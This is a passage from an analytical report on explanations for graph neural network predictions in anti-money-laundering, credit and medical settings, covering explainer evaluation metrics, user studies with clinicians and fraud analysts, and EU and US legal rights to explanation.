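The data are all simulated and contain 1.56 million payments among 6,576 accounts over 270 days. Of these payments, 2,995 are criminal and follow patterns such as circular flows and networks of money mules. The graph network is an event model with a memory of each account. Removing this memory cut the detector's area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well it ranks criminal payments above others, from 0.172 to 0.073.

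A search-based explainer, which alters the input many times and reruns the model, took a median of 576 milliseconds per payment. Abolfadl trained a second network to imitate its results in a single pass, and this copy took 2.4 milliseconds. To check the copy, Abolfadl compared the top five edges from each explainer on 57 payments, using

overlap = edges in both lists / edges in either list

The overlap was 0.904, but this is weak evidence that the explainers agree, because the median payment had only one candidate edge. With one candidate, both lists consist of that edge, and the overlap is 1 whatever score the copy gives it. The same is true for any number of candidates up to five, because a top-five list includes them all.

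With more than five candidates, chance alone can still produce a fairly high overlap. A copy that picked five edges at random would get these scores on average:

| Candidate edges | Expected overlap of a random copy |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.15 |

A median of one means that at least 29 of the 57 payments had no more than one candidate, so they could not be used to detect a bad copy. Abolfadl also measured a correlation of −0.038 between the two explainers' rankings. This figure is equally uninformative and is not evidence of failure, because a single edge has no ranking and the software records a zero in such cases. Abolfadl reports both figures as a null result and recommends that researchers always publish the number of candidates.

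Fidelity scores have the same problem. If there is only one candidate edge and the explainer selects it, keeping only the explanation leaves the neighbourhood unchanged, so fidelity-minus is a perfect 0. Removing the explanation removes the only edge, so every explainer gets the same fidelity-plus, and neither score can distinguish a good explainer from one that picks at random.

Small neighbourhoods may be common among the alerts that investigators see. Abolfadl's detector gave its highest scores mostly to payments to new recipients, which have almost no history. One remedy is to report results separately for each number of candidate events. Another is to let the explainer consider more past events. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (2026) does this by tracing an event model's memory back to earlier events. On two datasets, fidelity improved at first as the search reached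 further back, then got worse, which the paper attributes to the larger number of candidates.

Even a meaningful overlap of 0.9 would show only that the fast explainer agrees with the slow one, not whether the slow one is faithful to the detector. The system's decision times, under 8 milliseconds for 99% of payments, come from a different model based on decision trees, and Abolfadl has not deployed the graph network.

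### Known laundering rings

Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, tested explanations on larger neighbourhoods. Their data come from an IBM simulator, although the paper's title refers to real-world detection. The dataset contains about 5 million transactions among 518,573 accounts, and the simulator records which transactions belong to the same laundering ring. The detector is a static graph attention network that takes each transaction's time as a feature.

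For 35 illicit transactions, five from each of seven types of ring, the researchers compared the top-ranked edges with the rest of the ring. The average overlap was 21.4% for GNNExplainer, 10.5% for attention weights and 1.0% for random edges. In a ring with ten other transactions, 21.4% corresponds to finding three or four of them. The researchers also gave each method the number of edges to return, which an investigator would not know.

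Scores varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of ring. GNNExplainer reached 35% on rings where many accounts pay into one, but only 8% on rings where money gathers in one account and then spreads out again. Attention weights reached 13% on the second type. On layered rings, called stacks, GNNExplainer scored 4%, partly because only a quarter of the ring was close enough for its messages to reach the transaction.

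Shahbazi and colleagues call this overlap faithfulness, but it measures agreement with a planted ring that the detector may not have used. They also ran GNNExplainer on two weaker detectors, where the average overlap was only 12% and 14%. The explainer may have performed worse on those models, or it may have correctly shown that they relied less on the ring. Deleting the ring's edges and measuring the change in each detector's score would help to distinguish these possibilities.

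Links between transactions can make fraud detection less accurate. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, studied Elliptic, a public dataset of Bitcoin transactions in which the share of fraud falls from 11.6% to 0.3% during the test period. A graph network had an F1 score of 0.290 with the real links, 0.316 with none and 0.380 with shuffled ones. Maganti's explanation is that most neighbours of a fraudulent transaction are lawful, and their messages make the fraud look lawful too. The same type of network reached 0.689 when it saw no links from the test period during training, so the result may not hold for better-trained models.

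Maganti did not run an explainer, but such a network would be a hard case for one. A faithful explanation of a missed fraud might highlight the lawful neighbours, because they lowered the score. An investigator could easily mistake them for accomplices. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) points out that GNNExplainer's scores are always positive, so they don't show whether an edge raised or lowered the prediction.

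### Counterfactuals for investigators

A counterfactual shows the direction of a payment's effect on the score. For reports to investigators, Abolfadl prefers statements such as "removing these two payments moves the score below threshold". Investigators can look up those payments in the account's records, and the statement concerns the decision the bank has to make. They can't check a list of importance scores against the records in the same way.

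But the statement leaves a lot out. Suppose ten payments each add 0.09 to an account's score, for a total of 0.90, and the threshold is 0.75. Removing any two lowers the score to 0.72, so the statement is true of 45 pairs, and the report gives only one. If the account holder shows that those two payments were rent, the bank might close the case without examining the other eight, which are equally suspicious. Removing the two named payments brings the score below the threshold, but those two alone would produce a score of only 0.18, which is the weakness Du and colleagues describe. Listing several alternative pairs, or giving every payment's score alongside the counterfactual, would make the omission visible.

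The statement also does not establish that the two payments are criminal or explain why they affected the model's output. Deleting them may create an account that could not exist, such as one that spends money it never received, and the detector's score for such an account may be arbitrary.

A counterfactual also depends on where the threshold lies. Abolfadl converted the decision-tree model to a portable file format, which changed the average score by less than one ten-millionth. The threshold was only 0.0004, and the rounding differences pushed 774 of 303,129 payments across it, increasing the number of alerts by 12%. A counterfactual that barely crosses the threshold in one version of a model may therefore fail in another, so an investigator should also see how far the score falls.

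Abolfadl's system can also produce counterfactuals that involve no specific payments, by changing a summary feature of the account, such as the number of recent transfers, until the score falls below the threshold. It originally used the same sentence template for both kinds of result, and one draft of a suspicious activity report to the authorities stated that "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)". This implied that the system had evidence from transactions when it did not. The corrected version describes such a result as a statement about "an aggregate indicator, not about any identified transaction".

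Explanations based on features can leave out the graph's contribution to a prediction. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026) includes an analysis of 2,000 card transactions, half of them fraudulent. The analysis explains a graph network's scores through each transaction's own features while holding the messages from its neighbours fixed. The paper acknowledges that this does not explain what the graph contributes. An investigator would learn how a transaction's own details affected its score, but not whether its neighbours caused the alert.

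## Human reviewers and the legal duty to explain

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still not help the person who reads it. A cardiologist or a fraud investigator has to notice when the model is wrong, and experiments can measure how well they do this. A loan applicant has to understand a refusal well enough to dispute it, and the law determines what explanation they must receive.

### Clinicians who see wrong predictions

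The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomized study from 2023 that tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image explanations of the predictions. The models analysed X-rays and were not graph networks.

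Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with each kind of prediction.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a moderate benefit is possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave much of the loss.

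The explanations showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the clinicians' accuracy still fell sharply. A more faithful explainer would not have fixed this, because the clinicians would still have had to recognize that the highlighted feature was irrelevant and then give the prediction less weight.

Explanations may also add little when the model is helpful. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment, also using image models, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map, about 7 more correct readings out of 875, was not significant. The surgeons saw the map only on their third reading of the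 same scans, so practice may explain even this small gain.

Only eight of the 51 studies in the review were rated as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 118 people were randomly assigned to one of three kinds of explanation, and counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, and higher trust is a benefit only when the model is reliable.

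*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* measured how participants' confidence changed when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, then reviewed them with either an AI prediction alone or a prediction and an explanation. When the AI was wrong, average confidence fell by 0.056 with the prediction alone and by 0.154 with the explanation. When it was right, confidence rose by 0.296 with the prediction alone and by 0.409 with the explanation. Explanations thus seemed to move confidence in the right direction in both cases, but the standard errors were large, and wrong predictions still led some participants to change a correct answer.

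Many experiments can't detect such errors because the AI is never wrong in them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used a mock-up algorithm that gave only correct advice, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. With this design, anything that persuades people to follow the advice improves their accuracy, even if it doesn't describe how the algorithm works.

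One of the few studies of clinicians that did use a graph network has the same limitation. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, experts diagnosed five people from their recorded attributes, then judged the network's prediction and its rationale. The cases covered Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment and normal cognition. The network was right about all five, and 43 of the experts' 55 diagnoses were right.

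In 71% of responses, the experts accepted both the prediction and the rationale. In 14%, they accepted the prediction but not the rationale, which shows that some experts judged the two separately. In the other 15%, they rejected a correct prediction. The study can't show whether an expert would have caught a wrong prediction, and agreement with the rationale measures its plausibility.

### Fraud analysts at work

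Fraud review is easier to test realistically, because analysts make many similar decisions and the outcome of a payment often becomes known later. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) used a deployed model that scored the fraud risk of payments to an online retailer. Analysts accepted or declined the payments the model was uncertain about, using the score, an explanation and transaction details such as the shipping address and billing email. The experiment measured these decisions rather than the analysts' opinions of the explanations. The model scored each transaction from its features and did not use a graph of accounts.

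*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to real work and, unlike the earlier study, found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods it tested improved on showing analysts only the data and the score. The disagreement is a reason to be cautious about small experiments of this kind, since apparently minor design choices can decide the result.

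Interviews with the analysts suggest why explanations might not help. One analyst carefully checked each explanation against the data, but expected to work faster once they trusted the explanations. That speed would come from checking less, which is safe only if the explanations are reliable. Analysts also wanted explanations they could easily verify elsewhere in the record or compare with their team's usual reasoning. A named payment is easier to check in these ways than an importance score.

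A convincing experiment on a graph network would include wrong predictions and a placebo. Suppose investigators review a mixture of correct and false alerts, and an explanation raises the share of false alerts they dismiss from 30% to 45%. If it also raises the share of correct alerts they dismiss from 5% to 20%, it has only made them more sceptical of alerts in general. A third group should see randomly chosen edges in the same display. If this group does as well as the group shown the real explanation, the benefit comes from having something to look at, not from the edges the explainer selected.

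### The right to an explanation in European data law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

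The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, the assessment company, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and gave her a score that indicated very good credit. If the Austrian court's account is right, the company had explained a different result from the one used to refuse her the contract.

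The CJEU held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. In the terms used for explainers, "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible account of some other calculation is not enough. The judgment also requires the explanation to be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not meet that requirement, nor would a printout of the 2,232 mask values that GNNExplainer produced for each solar forecast in Verdone and colleagues' study.

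The court suggested that one acceptable form of explanation is to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which is easy to verify on the model but can leave out most of what mattered. In the earlier example, the report to the investigator named only two of ten equally suspicious payments.

Verification was a central issue in the case. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had listed what the customer would need in order to check the company's account:

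- the personal data used and the value assigned to her for each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value
- scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers

The CJEU did not make this list a general minimum. When a company argues that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. So the person may receive a short explanation while the authority or court checks whether it is true. This check works only if they can rerun the model or have someone who can.

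A decision can still fall under these rules when a person signs off on it. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, under the earlier SCHUFA judgment a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. A similar question might arise if an investigator approves nearly every alert without examining it, although SCHUFA concerned a score that one company supplied to another.

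### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act sets out duties towards both the people who operate a system and those it affects. The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the current text on transparency, which requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organizations that use them, to interpret the output. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The required contents do not expressly include a figure for the accuracy of the explanations themselves.

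The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to enable reviewers to interpret the output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an AI system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) analyse the legal consequences of naming this bias in the act. The Michigan experiment suggests that awareness is not enough, because clinicians made errors even when the screen showed them a reason for doubt. A test of whether reviewers override wrong predictions would give better evidence of effective oversight than a warning in the instructions.

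Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include consumer credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. Systems on the market by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A provider could argue that retraining a network on new data leaves its design unchanged, even though retraining can change which edges the network uses.

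Article 86 gives affected people their own right to an explanation. The current text, published as the European Commission's *Article 86*, requires the deployer to explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can cover a loan officer's decision based on a score. But it covers only Annex III systems, excludes one category of them, and does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

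The starting date of this right is not entirely clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus left the general application date unchanged. But the section that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also covers the whole act, not just Articles 13 and 14. Read literally, it means that a bank already using a credit-scoring network owes no one an explanation under Article 86 unless it significantly changes the network's design after that date. A court might reject this reading because the right would then apply to almost nothing for 16 months. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

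*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that the standard from the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should also apply to Article 86. BEUC wants deployers to disclose the specific data used and how that data led to the outcome, and to give reasons whenever they refuse an explanation. These are recommendations for future guidelines, not existing duties, but the first would be hard to meet with an explainer that returns only importance scores.

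Whether any of this applies to a particular graph network depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists consumer credit scores as high-risk, but not systems used solely to decide on margin credit for trading or to monitor a lender's own exposure after it has granted a loan. Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services* reports that systems intended mainly to detect fraud fall outside the high-risk category, and that systems against money laundering usually do too. For the kinds of models described in earlier sections, the position is roughly this:

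| Use | Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act | Article 86 of the AI Act | GDPR right to an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit score | From 2 December 2027 | Yes, with the doubts about timing and overlap | If the decision is solely automated, or a lender draws strongly on the score |
| ECG classifier certified as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 | No, unless the use is also in Annex III | Unlikely if a clinician really decides |
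| Money-laundering alert | Usually not | Usually not | Possibly, if the system blocks an account by itself; national law may restrict the right |
| Forecast of a stock index | No | No | No, because it is not about a person |

A hospital could therefore owe explanations for one system but not another. The Commission's examples of Annex III systems include software that sets the order of patients in an emergency department without diagnosing them. An ECG classifier in the same department would normally be high-risk only as a medical device, so a patient would have no right under Article 86 to learn which leads influenced the classification.

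### Rules in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which predates these models, entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the act, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor considered or scored. A lender therefore can't pick a familiar-sounding reason from a standard list if its network relied on something else. This is another legal requirement for faithfulness, and it applies whether or not a person made the final decision.

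No equivalent rule for medical devices entitles each patient to reasons. In 2024, the Food and Drug Administration and Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles that recommend telling users about a device's purpose, performance and limitations, and about its logic where that information is available. The principles are not binding and contain no test for whether an explanation is faithful.

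Bank supervisors have focused on models rather than individual decisions. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called for independent experts to challenge a bank's models. They also called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand its operation, limitations and main assumptions. The results of removal tests and random controls would belong in this documentation, but an attribution map for one customer would add little to it.

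### One explanation, three readers

Suppose a lender's network estimates the risk that applicant A will not repay a loan. It reads 60 days of activity in A's account and in the accounts with which A exchanges money. The risk score is 0.62, above the limit of 0.50, so the lender refuses the loan. An explainer returns "edge B to A, steps 40 to 48".

The applicant can't use this output as it stands. The time steps are easy to convert to dates, and if the window began on 1 April, they run from 10 to 18 May. But the output doesn't show whether the edge raised or lowered the risk, or whether its effect was large enough to change the decision. To find out, the lender has to remove B's payments on those days and rerun the model. If the score falls to 0.48, the lender can tell A that the loan would have been approved without those payments.

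The explanation also depends on how the payments are removed. Suppose suppressing the messages from B's payments lowers the score only to 0.55, while structural deletion lowers it to 0.48. A reviewer who reported the first result would tell A that the payments made no difference to the decision, and one who reported the second would tell her that they did. Structural deletion fits A's question better, because if B had never paid her, the network would have calculated its weights without those payments.

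Even then, A may not know what to contest. The message along the edge carries B's state, which can include B's debts and, after further rounds of message passing, information about B's other contacts. "Payments from B" suggests that the payments were the problem, when the network may have lowered A's score because B was overdrawn. In an event model, Sussek and Heindorf's method would help to separate these possibilities, because it divides an event's score among its features, its timing and the information passed on by its source. In a time-then-graph model, the explanation can't attach "steps 40 to 48" to the edge without further analysis of the encoder.

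B also has rights. A can already see B's payments on her bank statement, but not B's overdraft. If the network learned the link from similar spending patterns, A may never have heard of B. Graph networks routinely create this conflict between A's and B's rights, because they use one account's data in predictions about another. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the lender has to submit the protected information to an authority or court instead of simply withholding everything. The authority or court then weighs A's right against B's.

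For a loan officer reviewing the case, the explanation is mainly a place to start looking. It is useful if the officer can open the nine days of payments with one click and see that they were B's share of the rent. That would meet the fraud analysts' request for something they could verify. But the explanation doesn't show what the network ignored. If A's salary is now paid into an account at another bank, no edge in the graph represents it, so no explainer of this model can identify it. A reviewer who checks only the highlighted payments could confirm every detail and still approve a bad refusal. Asking the officer to record a provisional decision before seeing the score and explanation would encourage a wider search, and would later show how often the officer changed that decision after seeing them.

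An auditor reviewing a decision a year later needs much more than the explanation. The model may have changed by then, and so may the graph, especially if the lender recomputes the graph's links every week, as in one of Wade's stock networks. To reproduce the result, the auditor needs the original input window and graph, the model version, the score and the threshold. Reproducing the explanation also requires the explainer's version, settings and random seed, the type of removal, and the number of candidate edges. The record should include the model's file format, because converting it can push payments across the alert threshold, as Abolfadl found. It should also show what the loan officer saw and whether the officer overrode the score.

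All three readers can start from the same eight words of output, but each needs something the explainer didn't return. The applicant needs a tested consequence and an understandable reason, the officer needs independent evidence, and the auditor needs enough stored data to repeat the calculation.

### Interpretable models or tested explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining a black box afterwards. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation, such as a short list of rules or a score that adds up a few points.

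Rudin mainly objects that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the model, it would be equivalent to the model, and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model's behaviour in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. She also objects that a map of which parts of the input influenced a prediction doesn't show how the network used them. For example, such a map wouldn't show that the ECG network detects an electrical hum instead of the infarction.

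Her proposal that developers should have to look for an interpretable model before deploying a black box depends on her claim that, for data with meaningful features such as credit records, interpretable models often perform as well as complex ones. Some results in graph learning support at least the requirement to look. Wade's recurrent network, which used no graph, forecast stock volatility almost as well as the best correlation-based graph model. A recurrent network isn't interpretable either, but a bank that hasn't compared its graph network with simpler models has no basis for claiming that the complexity is necessary.

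The claim is harder to apply to raw signals. An ECG recording contains thousands of readings, each of which means little alone. A developer can build an interpretable model from measured features, such as the height of a particular wave in each lead, but the model can't use a pattern that nobody thought to measure. Choosing a network described as interpretable isn't enough either, because the self-explaining networks that Azzolin and colleagues studied could predict correctly while highlighting irrelevant inputs. Rudin argues for models whose calculations people can follow, which excludes most of those networks.

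Defenders of post-hoc explanation can reply that medicine already uses treatments whose mechanism is poorly understood, provided that trials show they work. On this view, a complex model is acceptable if developers validate its predictions on new patients or customers and publish the measured error of its explanations, so that people don't trust those explanations too much.

Publishing a measured error rate for explanations is reasonable, but error is harder to define for an explanation than for a prediction. A prediction of default eventually turns out right or wrong. The measured fidelity of an explanation depends on how inputs are removed, what values replace them and how large the explanation is, so a published percentage means little unless these are reported too. An average also doesn't show which explanations failed. Suppose a lender tests its explanations on 1,000 refusals and finds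 that in 80 of them, deleting the named payments changes the score no more than deleting random ones does. Publishing an error rate of 8% is honest, but an applicant still can't tell whether her explanation is one of the 80.

The lender could instead run the test on every refusal before sending the explanation. If the named payments fail, it can withhold the explanation and have an officer decide the case without the score. This partly answers Rudin's objection, because the lender can see which explanations fail. The test takes only a few extra runs of the model. However, passing it doesn't make an explanation complete, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data.

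For consumer credit, Rudin has the better case. Applicants are entitled to accurate reasons, the data consist largely of meaningful features, and an explanation that uses other people's accounts creates legal problems that a simpler model avoids. A lender who still wants a graph network should have to show how much it improves predictions over an interpretable model on recent applicants. The case for post-hoc explanation is stronger for ECGs, where the cardiologist can check the prediction against the recording and the patient's symptoms and blood tests. There, validating the model on other hospitals' patients protects people more than the map does, and it is better not to show the cardiologist a map that has failed its removal tests.
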